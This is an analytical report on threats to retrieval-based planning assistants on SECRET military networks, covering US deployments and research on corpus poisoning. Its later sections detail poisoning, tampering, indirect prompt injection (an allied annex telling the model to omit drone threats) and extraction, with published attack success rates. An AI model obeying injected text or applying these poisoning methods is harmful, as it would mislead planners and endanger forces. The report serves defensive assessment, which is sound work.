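# Military planning assistants on SECRET data: the threats they face and what a complete assurance case must cover

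## How a retrieval assistant over SECRET plans works and who would attack it

A planning assistant is a language model that answers military planners' questions and drafts parts of plans, using documents that software retrieves for each question. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model learned to use language from public text and contains nothing about yesterday's fuel returns or the current operation order, so the software finds the relevant passages and supplies them with the question. Armed forces want these assistants on classified networks because the plans are there. The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, citing Reuters, lists mission planning and weapons targeting among the uses of those networks.

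Training the model on the secret documents would be a simpler design, but it would blend them all into the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), and nobody could then switch off one document for one user. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst interviewed in *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), called the problem "kind of a Catch-22" because a model with too little secret material is useless, while one with enough can reveal too much. Retrieval keeps the secrets in a separate library, where administrators can control access for each question. The safety of an answer then depends on the library, the search and the software that connects them to the model, and someone can attack each of these.

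### The example headquarters

A fictional American-led joint headquarters, which commands land, sea and air forces, is planning to move a multinational brigade through a friendly country. Its planners work on a SECRET network with no connection to the internet. The documents their assistant may search, called its corpus, are orders, intelligence summaries, logistics tables and reports from allies. The assistant can search these documents, answer questions and draft text, but it cannot issue orders.

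The headquarters runs the assistant on computing infrastructure rented from a commercial cloud provider. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which sets the security requirements for US military cloud services, divides the security duties in its *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025). The provider secures the physical hardware. The headquarters, as the customer or "mission owner", must secure everything above it, including network security devices, operating systems, applications and authentication, so most of what follows is its responsibility.

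A logistics planner asks whether the brigade's fuel convoy can cross the Orla bridge on day three. The operation order gives the route and the day. A logistics table lists a loaded tanker's weight as 36 tonnes, an allied engineers' report lists the bridge's weight limit as 40 tonnes, and an intelligence summary mentions drones near the eastern bank.

### One question, from import to log

Before the planner types anything, import software copies documents from file shares, message systems and the link to the allied network, and converts them to plain text. This conversion is difficult. German describes a company, Unstructured, whose whole business is turning messy files, from handwritten field notes to exotic classified formats, into a form that a database can search. If a scanned load table loses its column headings during conversion, the error will affect every later step.

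The software then splits each document, because the model works better with a handful of relevant paragraphs than with a whole annex. The engineers' report becomes a dozen passages of a few hundred words, one of which contains the load limit. Splitting the report may separate that figure from a caution on page one that the survey predates the spring floods. It may also separate the passage from its security markings. Ron Wilcom of Clarity Business Solutions argues in Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* that every passage needs its own tags for classification, caveats, source system, compartments and access list.

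An embedding model next turns each passage into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that passages of similar meaning lie close together. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), an experiment on altered passages, used a model that produces 384 numbers per passage and scaled every list to length 1. For a question q and a passage p, the similarity score is then

q · p = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + q₃₈₄p₃₈₄ = cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two lists, taken as directions in space. A score near 1 means that the two are close in meaning. Nothing in the sum reflects whether the passage is true, current or genuine.

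The index is the database that holds the embeddings, the passage text and the tags. When the planner submits the question, the software embeds it with the same model, discards passages whose tags bar this user, and ranks the rest by score. Many systems add a reranker, a second model that compares the question more closely with each of the top passages and reorders them. Özgür and Uygun (2024), in *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications*, proposed putting the access filter inside the database query, so that a document beyond the user's role or clearance never leaves the index.

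Prompt assembly joins the standing instructions, the planner's question and the best few passages into one continuous text. The standing instructions in *In RAG We Trust?* told the model to answer only from the supplied passages and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". Assembly treats a signed order and an unverified informant's report the same way. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) identifies this uniform treatment of retrieved text as a weakness because it offers no inherent protection against malicious instructions.

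The model generates its answer from this text. Here, it answers that the convoy can cross because the tanker weighs 36 tonnes and the bridge carries 40, but that the planner should note the drones. Generating the answer does not change the model's weights. The software attaches a citation to each statement so that the planner can open the source. A correct citation shows where a figure came from, but the figure may still be wrong.

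The last component is the audit log. Wilcom wants each entry to record who asked what, which model ran, what data the search retrieved and which filters applied. German reports that operators often set secure systems to delete questions and answers once a session ends. These aims conflict unless the audit log is kept separate from the assistant's working memory. Even then, a full log is a second store of secrets, and it would show an attacker what the planners care about. But investigators could not reconstruct a bad answer without it, so the example headquarters keeps its logs.

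| Step | What the system stores | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Import | Document copies, converted text, markings | Document authors, import staff, makers of the conversion software |
| Splitting | Passages with copied tags | Engineers who set passage length and tagging rules |
| Embedding | The embedding model, one list of numbers per passage | The model's supplier, system administrators |
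| Indexing | Embeddings, passage text and tags together | Index administrators, the import software's own account |
| Search | Filter rules, user permissions, cached results | Security staff, administrators of user accounts |
| Prompt assembly | Standing instructions, the assembled prompt for a short time | Engineers who maintain the instructions, anyone who controls the cache |
| Generation | Model weights and settings | The model's supplier, administrators who load updates |
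| Citation | Links from answers to documents | Application engineers, document-store administrators |
| Logging | Questions, answers, retrieved passages, filters, model version | Log administrators |

Planners appear in the right-hand column only because they write documents. This gives them more power than it seems to, since a draft that the assistant wrote last week can be imported this week as a source under the planner's name.

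### SECRET, need-to-know and releasability

In the United States, executive order *EO 13526*, as govinfo published it in 2010, applies Secret to information whose unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "serious damage" to national security, while Top Secret requires "exceptionally grave damage". The order also presumes that unauthorised disclosure of foreign government information, such as an allied report, causes damage. Other countries write their own definitions, and NATO has four levels, as listed by Özgür and Uygun: Restricted, Confidential, Secret and Cosmic Top Secret.

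Access to classified information in the United States generally requires eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the information, according to the IT Law Wiki, so clearance alone is not enough. A search tool erodes need-to-know more easily than the other two conditions. Brian Raymond, the former CIA analyst who runs Unstructured, told German that an Iraq analyst has no business reading covert reports on Chinese military technology, however high the analyst's clearance. At the example headquarters, the logistics planner may read the fuel tables but not the deception plan, although both are SECRET.

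Releasability also restricts access by nationality. A marking on the document names the countries whose cleared staff may see it, so a liaison officer from an ally outside that list is not allowed to read it, even with a SECRET clearance and a good reason. A passage should therefore reach the model only if the user's clearance, task and nationality all permit it. The design by Özgür and Uygun gives each user one clearance and one or more roles, with no separate field for nationality, so a headquarters that adopted it would have to express releasability through roles. If the assistant combines an American-only logistics table with an allied report, the answer carries the restrictions of both, and the ally that supplied the report may not be allowed to read it.

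All of this assumes that the markings are correct. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reported on a memo that attributes "dysfunction" to outdated classification procedures and calls for using AI to help manage them. Faster marking would help an assistant that filters on markings, but the filter would not catch errors in automated marking because it checks only the markings.

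### Impact Levels and the disputed IL7

The US military rates the clouds that host its information by Impact Level (IL), a scale separate from classification. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) bases the levels on the sensitivity of the information and the potential harm from losing its confidentiality, integrity or availability. IL2 covers public and low-sensitivity material. IL4 covers controlled unclassified information, which law or policy requires agencies to safeguard, and IL5 covers unclassified data that needs stronger protection, including data from national security systems. IL6 covers classified information up to SECRET.

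STIG Viewer's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide* (2024) specifies dedicated cloud infrastructure for IL6, in facilities approved for classified processing. DISA grants qualifying services a provisional authorisation, but the official responsible for the mission must still accept the risk of the particular use through an authority to operate. The distinction matters because a planning assistant can run on a properly authorised IL6 cloud and still show a planner the wrong document.

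Sources disagree on what IL7 means. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, which announced the 2026 agreements to put commercial models on classified networks, uses the term without defining it. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* applies it to environments for top secret, highly sensitive or critical national security information. But Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026) describes both IL6 and IL7 networks as approved for information up to the secret level.

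DISA's scale stops at IL6, and its current guides exclude missions above SECRET. An older edition had a section titled "Beyond Level 6", which DISA deleted in March 2016 "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to its *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide Revision History* (2016). In a description reported by Edwards (2026) in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*, Oracle, one of the eight companies, lists Impact Levels 2, 4, 5 and 6 and then names Top Secret and Special Access Programs separately, without using the term IL7. IL7 most likely means hosting above SECRET, since on Martin's account it would add nothing to IL6. But DISA has published no standard for IL7, so the label is poor evidence that a system has met any particular set of controls. The example headquarters works at IL6.

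### Poisoning, tampering, injection and extraction

Poisoning means placing false or manipulative content in training data or the corpus so that the assistant gives wrong answers. At the headquarters, a forged engineers' report puts the Orla bridge limit at 25 tonnes, and the assistant advises taking a longer coastal road. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that such content persists across queries and sessions, so one forgery can mislead every planner who asks about the bridge. But the forgery can fail at several stages. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026), the software first cuts the document into passages at points the attacker did not choose, and the attacker's text must then come up in the search, survive reranking and influence the answer.

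Tampering is unauthorised change to the model, index, prompts, software or logs. An intruder who changes the bridge's load limit in the cached passage from 40 tonnes to 60 can get a heavy tank transporter approved to cross, even though the engineers' report is still correct. *In RAG We Trust?* studies passages rewritten after retrieval and before prompt assembly, and lists a compromised cache, a document store edited in place and a faulty rendering step as possible causes. A planner who opens the citation will discover an altered cache, because the original still reads 40. If the attacker edited the stored document, opening the citation won't reveal the change, because that document also reads 60.

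Injection is text that arrives as data but that the model treats as an instruction. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, where a user tries to override the system's instructions, from indirect injection, where the instruction is in a retrieved document. In the example, an allied annex contains an instruction to leave out threats on the eastern bank, and the model omits the drones from its answer. The omission is hard to spot because the remaining figures are all true.

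Extraction is the recovery of protected information from answers, embeddings, model weights or logs. For example, a planner without access to the deception plan might ask permitted questions about ferry bookings, fuel and radio silence, and work out the plan's date from the answers. Wilcom uses the term "data spill" for a cruder failure, in which the search retrieves a document above the analyst's access level and the analyst sees only a summary. Older US guidance from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) uses that term only for classified or sensitive information that reaches an unaccredited or unauthorised system. An incident procedure based on that definition could miss a case where the information never left the SECRET network.

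### Who would attack it

Someone who writes an upstream document needs no account on the network. This could be a clerk in an allied ministry, a contractor who surveys ports, or a journalist whose article is quoted in an intelligence summary. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* assumes this kind of adversary, who can influence the corpus but cannot modify the model, the system prompts or the application. Such a person can attempt poisoning and indirect injection. They would have to guess what planners will ask, but this is fairly easy in military planning, since every movement plan involves questions about bridges and fuel. They don't need the exact wording either, because *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes methods that tune false text to work across a range of likely questions.

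How useful this position is to an attacker depends on the import rules. *ToxicRAG* (2026) assumes the attacker can add one document per target question to a corpus that the victim system later indexes, and leaves open whether any particular deployment would grant that access. Published poisoning rates measure what happens after a forged document enters the corpus, so a headquarters has to estimate separately how often one would enter.

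A supplier can alter the language model, the embedding model or the conversion software before it reaches the headquarters. So can one of the supplier's employees or an intruder in its systems. Wilcom treats models as part of the software supply chain and recommends rigorous scanning and testing of third-party models before use. One altered embedding model affects every search, but the supplier may know little about the operation and, if the network is isolated, may never learn whether the change had any effect.

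An intruder on the network has already taken over a workstation, a server or someone's account. From there, the intruder may be able to reach the index, the cache, the standing instructions and the logs, and so tamper with them or extract data without going through the assistant. Of the outside attackers, this one can do the most damage but has the most difficulty getting in. A break-in can also expose more than it could before the assistant was installed, because passages once scattered across a hundred file shares are now in one index, under whatever permissions its administrators chose.

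A malicious insider already has access to the system. A planner with a grievance can file a false report under a genuine name. An administrator can widen a filter, edit a passage and, if they also control the logs, delete the record of those changes. Clearance procedures reduce the number of such people, but those who design the technical controls have to assume that one exists.

The authorised user who asks too much may intend no harm. Before the assistant, a user curious about a neighbouring operation had to search for an afternoon and perhaps have an awkward conversation with the document's owner, but now they can just type a question. Raymond worried about an analyst who asks for the real names of all assets in some Asian county. A filter that works will refuse that request. The series of questions about ferries and radio silence is harder to stop, because each question is proper on its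 own and the user learns something they should not know only by combining the answers.

### What isolation from the internet leaves open

Isolation prevents a stranger on the internet from questioning the assistant, sending it a message or receiving data from it through a web request. Placing the model inside the enclave, as Wilcom recommends, keeps prompts and answers out of a supplier's systems. Separation may also have limited the damage in November 2026, when intruders breached an unclassified US intelligence system. A person familiar with the matter told DiMolfetta that the disruption did not affect classified systems (*CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*, 2026). That is one unnamed person's account, and it concerns the network boundary rather than an AI system.

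Documents still have to cross that boundary, or the assistant would have nothing current to search. Staff carry in allied reports, contractor surveys and summaries of public news. The checks at the crossing look mainly for malicious code, forbidden file types and wrong markings, so they can miss a false bridge limit in a well-formed report. Software updates have to cross too, and they may arrive late. Wilcom notes that commercial cloud regions receive new AI services and security enhancements much earlier than government ones, so an isolated system may run for months with a flaw that its supplier has already fixed elsewhere. People also cross the boundary every day. The insider and the over-curious user already work inside it, and a person can memorize information and carry it out even when no network connection leads outside.

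The boundary therefore hinders theft more than deception. An upstream author whose hidden instruction makes the model reveal a plan cannot receive the answer unless someone inside carries it out, but an author who only wants the convoy sent along the coastal road needs no reply. Isolation does deprive that author of feedback, which some attacks require. The weaker attacker in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* must query the reranker's scores, which nobody outside a SECRET network could do. The attacker in *ToxicRAG* avoids this obstacle by writing the false documents without seeing any output from the target system and checking them against a substitute model.

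## The United States deployments, from Thunderforge to the classified-network agreements

Thunderforge is the closest public counterpart to the example headquarters' assistant. It is a planning system for American combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region or for a function such as transport. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology for military use, announced it in March 2025. Since then the Pentagon has opened an unclassified AI platform to its whole workforce and signed agreements to put commercial models on classified networks. Public accounts often conflate the three efforts, although they differ in classification and in how far along they are.

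### Thunderforge

DIU gave the prototype contract to Scale AI, whose agents (programs in which a language model uses other software to carry out a series of steps) form the core of the system. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*, Anduril contributes its Lattice software and Microsoft provides a language model. Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* reports that DIU did not disclose the contract's value. Indo-Pacific Command and European Command were to receive the system first, for campaign development, theatre-wide resource allocation and strategic assessment.

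DIU's more specific solicitation sought software that could summarise large volumes of planning information, draft operation plans and orders, and automatically wargame courses of action (alternative ways of carrying out a mission). The example assistant does the first two. Automated wargaming adds a risk, because a forged bridge limit in the corpus could distort both the draft plan and the simulation meant to test it.

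In February 2025, before the award, Indo-Pacific Command's commander, Admiral Samuel Paparo, said his headquarters was already using a language model and extending it to more staff. He said it was not a replacement for human decisions.

Most of the evidence of what happened next comes from the vendor. In January 2026, the Scale AI blog post *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026) still described much of the planning system in the future tense, with agents that "will be designed to run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight". In May the Pentagon gave Scale AI a $500 million contract, five times the size of its contract from the previous September. But *Pentagon awards $500M contract to Meta-backed Scale AI* (Gokmen, 2026) lists Thunderforge as a separate activity, so the larger sum is not evidence that Thunderforge grew.

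That same month, DIU's director, Owen West, sent a House subcommittee a written statement, *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture* (West, 2026), which does not mention Thunderforge. The omission proves little, since West had been in the job for seven weeks and wrote largely about weapons and procurement. He also wrote that commercial technologies often get stuck waiting for an authority to operate and access to classified infrastructure.

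By October, *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of a Breaking Defense item, was describing the technology as deployed through Thunderforge across both commands. It also reported that planning teams in an independent test completed mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with output at least as good. The item promotes a Scale AI eBook. The summary identifies the tester only as a leading defence research organisation and does not give the number of teams or the method for judging quality.

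Scale AI's advertisement, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, overstates the result. The test timed mission analysis, an early step in which staff work out what their orders require, but Scale AI promises 36% less "strategic and operational planning time". If mission analysis took a quarter of total planning time, cutting it by 36% would shorten planning by 9%.

Planners at both commands have probably used Thunderforge in some form, but it is unclear whether they use it for real plans, and on which network. Scale AI's *Scale is the AI partner for the US Public Sector* advertises models on SIPR, the military's SECRET network, and on top secret networks, but does not place Thunderforge on either.

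### Maven and the tools built during the Iran war

Evidence of operational use is better for the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform made by Palantir. Cameron Stanley heads the Pentagon's AI office, which has since become the Super Intelligence Office, according to Soldier Systems. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), he counted more than 50,000 Maven users and described new signals-intelligence feeds, so the platform evidently handles classified material. Maven does far more than answer questions from documents, but staff have built tools inside it for roughly that purpose.

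The best-described examples come from Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the other commands. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, interviewed the command's chief data and AI officer about specialists who worked beside operators during the Iran war. The specialists built about 33 tools in two weeks and aimed to deliver a first version of each within 24 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's summary of the interview, *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*. One tool picks out and summarises State Department cables likely to affect basing or overflight. Another summarises the past day for the commander in about 15 seconds, a task that used to take four to five people hours. About half the tools remain in use.

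The Vanguard USA found no second source for the number of tools, and nobody has independently verified the time savings. The published figures also measure only speed, so they would not show whether a 15-second summary had left out a withdrawn overflight permission. People outside the command write the cable tool's source material, which exposes the tool to the upstream author described earlier. A 24-hour deadline leaves little time to test the tool against hidden instructions. Maven's own controls may provide some protection against such instructions, but the published accounts do not describe those controls.

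### GenAI.mil, a separate platform for unclassified work

GenAI.mil reaches far more people than either system but holds no SECRET documents. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 as an IL5 platform, initially with Google's Gemini. It added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government on 31 August 2026, Military Times reported. Officials do not intend the models on GenAI.mil for combat. When the two models were added, the department was still developing and testing separate AI capabilities for classified networks.

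The official figures are hard to reconcile. Two come from the same 14 May hearing, one in Stanley's written statement and the other in spoken testimony by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, transcribed in Rev's *Military Innovation Hearing*. The July figure is from Kelley (2026), *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*.

| Date in 2026 | People who had used GenAI.mil | Agents | Source |
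|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | Over 1.3 million | "Hundreds of thousands" | War Department |
| 14 May, written | Over 1.2 million | Over 60,000 | Stanley |
| 14 May, spoken | 1.4 million | 100,000 | Michael, in Rev |
| 2 July | Almost 1.7 million | Not given | Kelley |
| 31 August | Over 1.7 million | Not given | Military Times |

These totals include everyone who has ever used the platform, not just regular users. Michael also reported 69 million prompts in five months, an average of about 49 per person, or ten a month. Some people will have used it daily, so many others must have rarely returned.

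The department's main planning example is an operations order from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. According to Military Times, the department told Congress in May that nine writers used GenAI.mil to produce a complete exercise order for the Southern Command area in six weeks, a job that would traditionally take a much larger staff six to nine months. The article does not name the witness, and Stanley's written statement does not include the claim.

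The claim is about speed and staff numbers. It does not show that the order was good, since the account mentions no second staff writing the same order for comparison, no count of errors and no review by the units that would have carried it out. The six to nine months used for comparison is also only the usual time for such orders. Because the corps worked on an unclassified platform, the exercise could not test whether a SECRET assistant would keep the deception plan from the logistics planner.

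After an April exercise at Fort Polk, an officer named Bell told Breaking Defense (2026) that AI helped his brigade issue a warning order in under half an hour, which left more time for wargaming. He did not find it helpful for developing courses of action. One unit's impression is also thin evidence, but it suggests that the savings come mainly from drafting, which would fit the corps's claim. An Army War College article, *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight*, warns that early claims of war-winning effects are likely to mislead without a methodical understanding of how the technology affects doctrine and resources.

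### The May 2026 agreements

On 1 May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy their AI on its IL6 and IL7 networks. The stated purpose was to "streamline data synthesis, elevate situational understanding, and augment warfighter decision-making". That would cover a planning assistant, though the announcement does not mention one. Michael described the signatories as a mixture of AI developers and infrastructure companies, so not all eight are supplying competing chatbots for the SECRET network.

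The only published term of use is that deployment must be for "lawful operational use". The announcement omits the contracts themselves, their value, the models covered, delivery dates and any testing requirements. It also describes deployment in the future tense, as something for which the companies will "provide resources". OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX, had each already reached an agreement with the department in February. The example headquarters still cannot tell from this information which models it could run at IL6 today.

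An earlier-stage project, ordered by the October memo on AI-assisted classification, would affect any assistant that filters documents by their markings. The memo requires a limited automated capability within 180 days, by early April 2027. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* also describes an Air Force notice that blamed outdated manual methods for high error rates and frequent overclassification. With such errors, an assistant would hide overclassified documents from planners who need them and show underclassified ones to people who should not see them.

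### Why Anthropic was left out

Anthropic's Claude was already in use on classified Pentagon networks, but the company is not among the eight. It had refused to allow the model to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which, Martin reported, barred the company from work with the Pentagon and its contractors.

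One practical argument for the Pentagon's position is that commanders already have to obey the law, and a supplier with its own list of forbidden uses could withhold a tool from a lawful operation at a bad moment. Senator Elizabeth Warren made the opposing argument in a letter to the defence secretary (Warren, 2026). No law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons, she wrote, and it regularly acquires commercial datasets that contain Americans' personal data. A promise to act lawfully would therefore rule out less than it appears to. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Warren asked whether the department plans to modify it. By her account, the department had previously agreed to Anthropic's limits and was now litigating to remove them.

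The dispute was still unresolved months later. In April, a federal court refused to lift the label. Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*, an opinion article from October, describes Anthropic's overall results in challenging the ban as mixed. Michael said on 1 May that the company remained a supply-chain risk, but he treated its Mythos model, known for its cyber capabilities, as a separate national security matter.

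Neither of Anthropic's limits would prevent a planner from asking about the Orla bridge. But the label could mislead a security officer, because it normally suggests a threat to sensitive data. Martin and Savage Minds both attribute the exclusion to the terms of use, and neither mentions tampering with the model. The label is therefore poor evidence about whether Claude is secure, and the other eight companies' agreements are equally poor evidence about whether their models are.

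### What changing the supplier does to the security evidence

Suppose the example headquarters had tested its assistant on 200 documents containing hidden instructions, and the model had obeyed the instructions in four. If the supplier then changes, that 2% rate applies only to the old model. The new model may obey the instructions in none of the documents or in forty. It may also differ in how closely it keeps to the retrieved passages, how accurately it cites them and what it does when they conflict. Engineers will probably rewrite the standing instructions to suit the new model, and that change will need testing too.

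Some evidence remains valid after a switch of model. The access filter inside the database, the import checks and the network boundary work the same way whichever model writes the answer, provided nobody altered them during the switch. If the embedding model also changes, less of the evidence holds. Lists of numbers from two embedding models are not comparable, so the software must embed every passage again and rebuild the index, and staff must check that every access tag came across correctly.

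Retesting takes time even for unclassified work. In June, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported OpenAI's expected launch date. ChatGPT arrived about two months later, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) described as "months of security testing". A former official said DISA and the National Security Agency test models as part of preparing them for the platform, though testing may not account for the whole delay.

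The Pentagon wants several suppliers so that it does not depend on one, and the Anthropic dispute shows why. A headquarters gains that independence only if it has already tested a second model with its own documents and instructions. Otherwise, when a supplier drops out, the headquarters must either stop using the assistant or run it on an untested model.

### Senator Warren's questions

In her letter of 6 July 2026, Warren asked ten questions and requested answers by 20 July, unclassified where practicable. In the first four, she requested the full contract terms and asked how the department chose the companies, which negotiations failed and whether it plans to add suppliers. She singled out Reflection, which had not publicly released a model. The next four concern safeguards, including the use of AI in selecting targets, how the department validates AI-generated targeting information, and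 the analysis of bulk data about Americans.

Warren's last two questions matter most for a planning assistant. They cover how the department decides which model to use for a particular task, and what internal tests it runs to compare the accuracy and soundness of different providers' models. A full answer would give a headquarters a starting point for its own evidence, but none of the ten questions covers how the department limits which documents a model can retrieve or whether it tests for hostile text inside them.

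### Systems shared with allies

Stanley's statement describes two shared systems that support aid to Ukraine. Sky Blue Environment gives the United States, NATO and the European Union a common digital workspace for security assistance and training, and it hosts the Pentagon's War Data Platform. Project Koravai is a joint and coalition registry for coordinating weapons, training and logistics. In the Pacific, Indo-Pacific Command has been developing a Mission Partner Environment to share intelligence with partner forces, and Paparo wanted AI to help pass data to recipients with different classification levels.

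None of these descriptions gives a classification level or mentions a language model that answers questions using allied plans, so they are not evidence that countries share a SECRET planning assistant. They do show that the data such an assistant would search is already moving into common systems.

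## Poisoning: false documents in a mission knowledge base

When several commands and allies contribute to the same corpus, any of them can pass on a false document. The document does harm only when the search selects it for a planner's question and the model changes its answer because of it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. A published attack success rate may cover only one of them.

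### Taking two of five places

Suppose a planner asks how much weight the Orla bridge can carry, and the software gives the model the five most similar passages (k = 5). Without an attack, their similarity scores are 0.82, 0.80, 0.78, 0.77 and 0.75. An attacker then adds two forged passages to the corpus, which score 0.84 and 0.79.

| Rank | Score | Passage | Reaches the model |
|---|---|---|---|
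| 1 | 0.84 | Forged engineers' report: limit 25 tonnes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.82 | Genuine engineers' report: limit 40 tonnes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.80 | Operation order: convoy route | Yes |
| 4 | 0.79 | Forged maintenance notice: limit 25 tonnes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.78 | Intelligence summary: drones near the bridge | Yes |
| 6 | 0.77 | Logistics table: loaded tanker weighs 36 tonnes | No |
| 7 | 0.75 | Older survey: limit 40 tonnes | No |

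The forgeries take two of the five places, which meets the retrieval condition. They also push out the older survey, which would have supported the true limit. The other three passages are genuine, but only one gives a limit, so the prompt contains the false limit of 25 tonnes twice and the true limit of 40 tonnes once. If both forgeries had scored below 0.75, the search would have left them out, and they would not have changed the answer however convincing they were.

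Once the forgeries are in the corpus, the chance that the attack works is a product:

P(attacker's answer) = P(retrieved) × P(attacker's answer | retrieved)

Zou and colleagues tested the whole chain on three public sets of factual questions, with databases of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. They added five false texts for each of 100 target questions per set. In the harder version of the attack, the attacker could not read the database or query the search system or the model. PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, still gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the target questions in the three sets. The size of the database gave little protection because a false text has to outrank only the few passages relevant to its question.

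Those rates come from forging enough texts to fill all five places. The attack succeeded in 35–54% of cases when Zou and colleagues made one of the five passages false, 56–76% with two and 93–100% with all five. If results for older models and general-knowledge questions carry over to military planning, the bridge example falls in the middle range.

They also tested the conditions separately. Text written only to match the question almost always reached the model, but it produced the attacker's answer in 2–6% of cases. Text that only stated the false answer, with nothing added to help the search find it, succeeded in 57%, 69% and 100% of cases on the three sets. A false bridge report could therefore mislead the headquarters' assistant even if the report's author did not know the assistant existed. Across 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, the false texts changed at most 0.4%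 of the answers, so a general accuracy test would probably miss them.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) disputes how practical PoisonedRAG is, arguing that it works only when the retrieved passages include more false texts than texts containing the correct answer. The 35–54% success rate with a single false passage seems to contradict this, but the four genuine passages in that test may not all have contained the correct answer. In the bridge example, most of the passages that give a limit are forged, even though most of the five retrieved passages are genuine. The 2025 paper's own attack, CorruptRAG, adds only one false text per target question and can also affect related questions, but the attacker must still choose a target question in advance.

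### The mission knowledge-base experiment

An experiment on a simulated military system removed that last requirement. The system comes from *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, April 2026), and it directs drones and ground vehicles around a guarded checkpoint. An operator types an order, the software retrieves the relevant operating rules, and a language model assigns tasks to the machines. A second "judge" step then checks the decision against the relevant policy. In the paper's tests, the best of four small open models completed every mission and responded in about four seconds, but the design assumed that all the rules were genuine. The judge was the same model with a different prompt, so a false policy that led the model to make a bad decision would probably also have led the judge to approve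 it.

*Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, July 2026) presented the attack. The system used Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, to direct three drones, two ground vehicles and a robot at five gates. Its knowledge base held 60 short rules, 20 each on workflow, rules of engagement and the machines' capabilities. For each order, a search gave the model the three most similar rules.

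The attacker in this experiment can add rules to the knowledge base and knows both the embedding model and the three categories, but cannot change existing rules, intercept orders or reach the model's weights. Solanki and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker to gain this access through a compromised upstream feed, an untrusted operator or the supply chain. An allied clerk at the example headquarters has less access, because the clerk's report must pass through import and the clerk may not know which embedding model the system uses.

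Each poisoned rule told all the machines to gather at one gate, which would leave the other gates unguarded. The researchers worded the rules to resemble operators' orders in general, so the attacker needed to know what operators usually talk about but not what they would ask. The paper also describes, as an untested illustration, a false rule of engagement that would allow machines to engage any approaching vehicle.

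When one of the 61 rules in the knowledge base (1.6%) was poisoned, it was among the three rules retrieved for 17 of 20 test orders (85%). With five poisoned rules, an average of 2.65 of the three retrieved rules were poisoned. Adding more, up to a quarter of the knowledge base, made little difference because nearly all the retrieved rules were already poisoned.

The experiment counted a mission as failed if any poisoned rule reached the model's context, so it measured only the retrieval condition. Solanki and colleagues describe the attack as corrupting mission decisions, but they do not report how many missions left a gate unguarded. In their example of an order to secure all the gates, the poisoned rule ranked first with a score of 0.8436, and a genuine rule requiring at least one machine at every gate ranked second with 0.8315. The model received both rules, which contradict each other,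 and the paper does not report which one it followed.

Multiplying the 85% by PoisonedRAG's 35–54% for one false passage gives 30–46%, which shows how far the rate of harmful decisions could fall below 85%. This range is not an estimate for this system, because the two figures come from different models and tasks, and one false rule in three may have more influence than one false passage in five.

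The 85% may not carry over to a large corpus either. A rule that vaguely resembles every order ranks well against 60 other short rules, but in a corpus with a dozen passages about the Orla bridge, a passage written to suit every possible question would probably rank below them. An attacker there would do better to target particular questions, as in PoisonedRAG.

### A detector fitted to known forgeries

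Solanki and colleagues also built a defence, which checks each retrieved rule in two ways. One check is a one-class support vector machine, a statistical method that draws a boundary around the genuine rules and flags anything outside it. The other uses the three categories. A genuine rule on engagement should lie close to other engagement rules and further from the rest, whereas the poisoned rules mixed the vocabulary of all three categories and lay at a similar distance from each. For a rule r, let d be the distance to the nearest rule in a category. The check then computes

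spread(r) = largest d − smallest d

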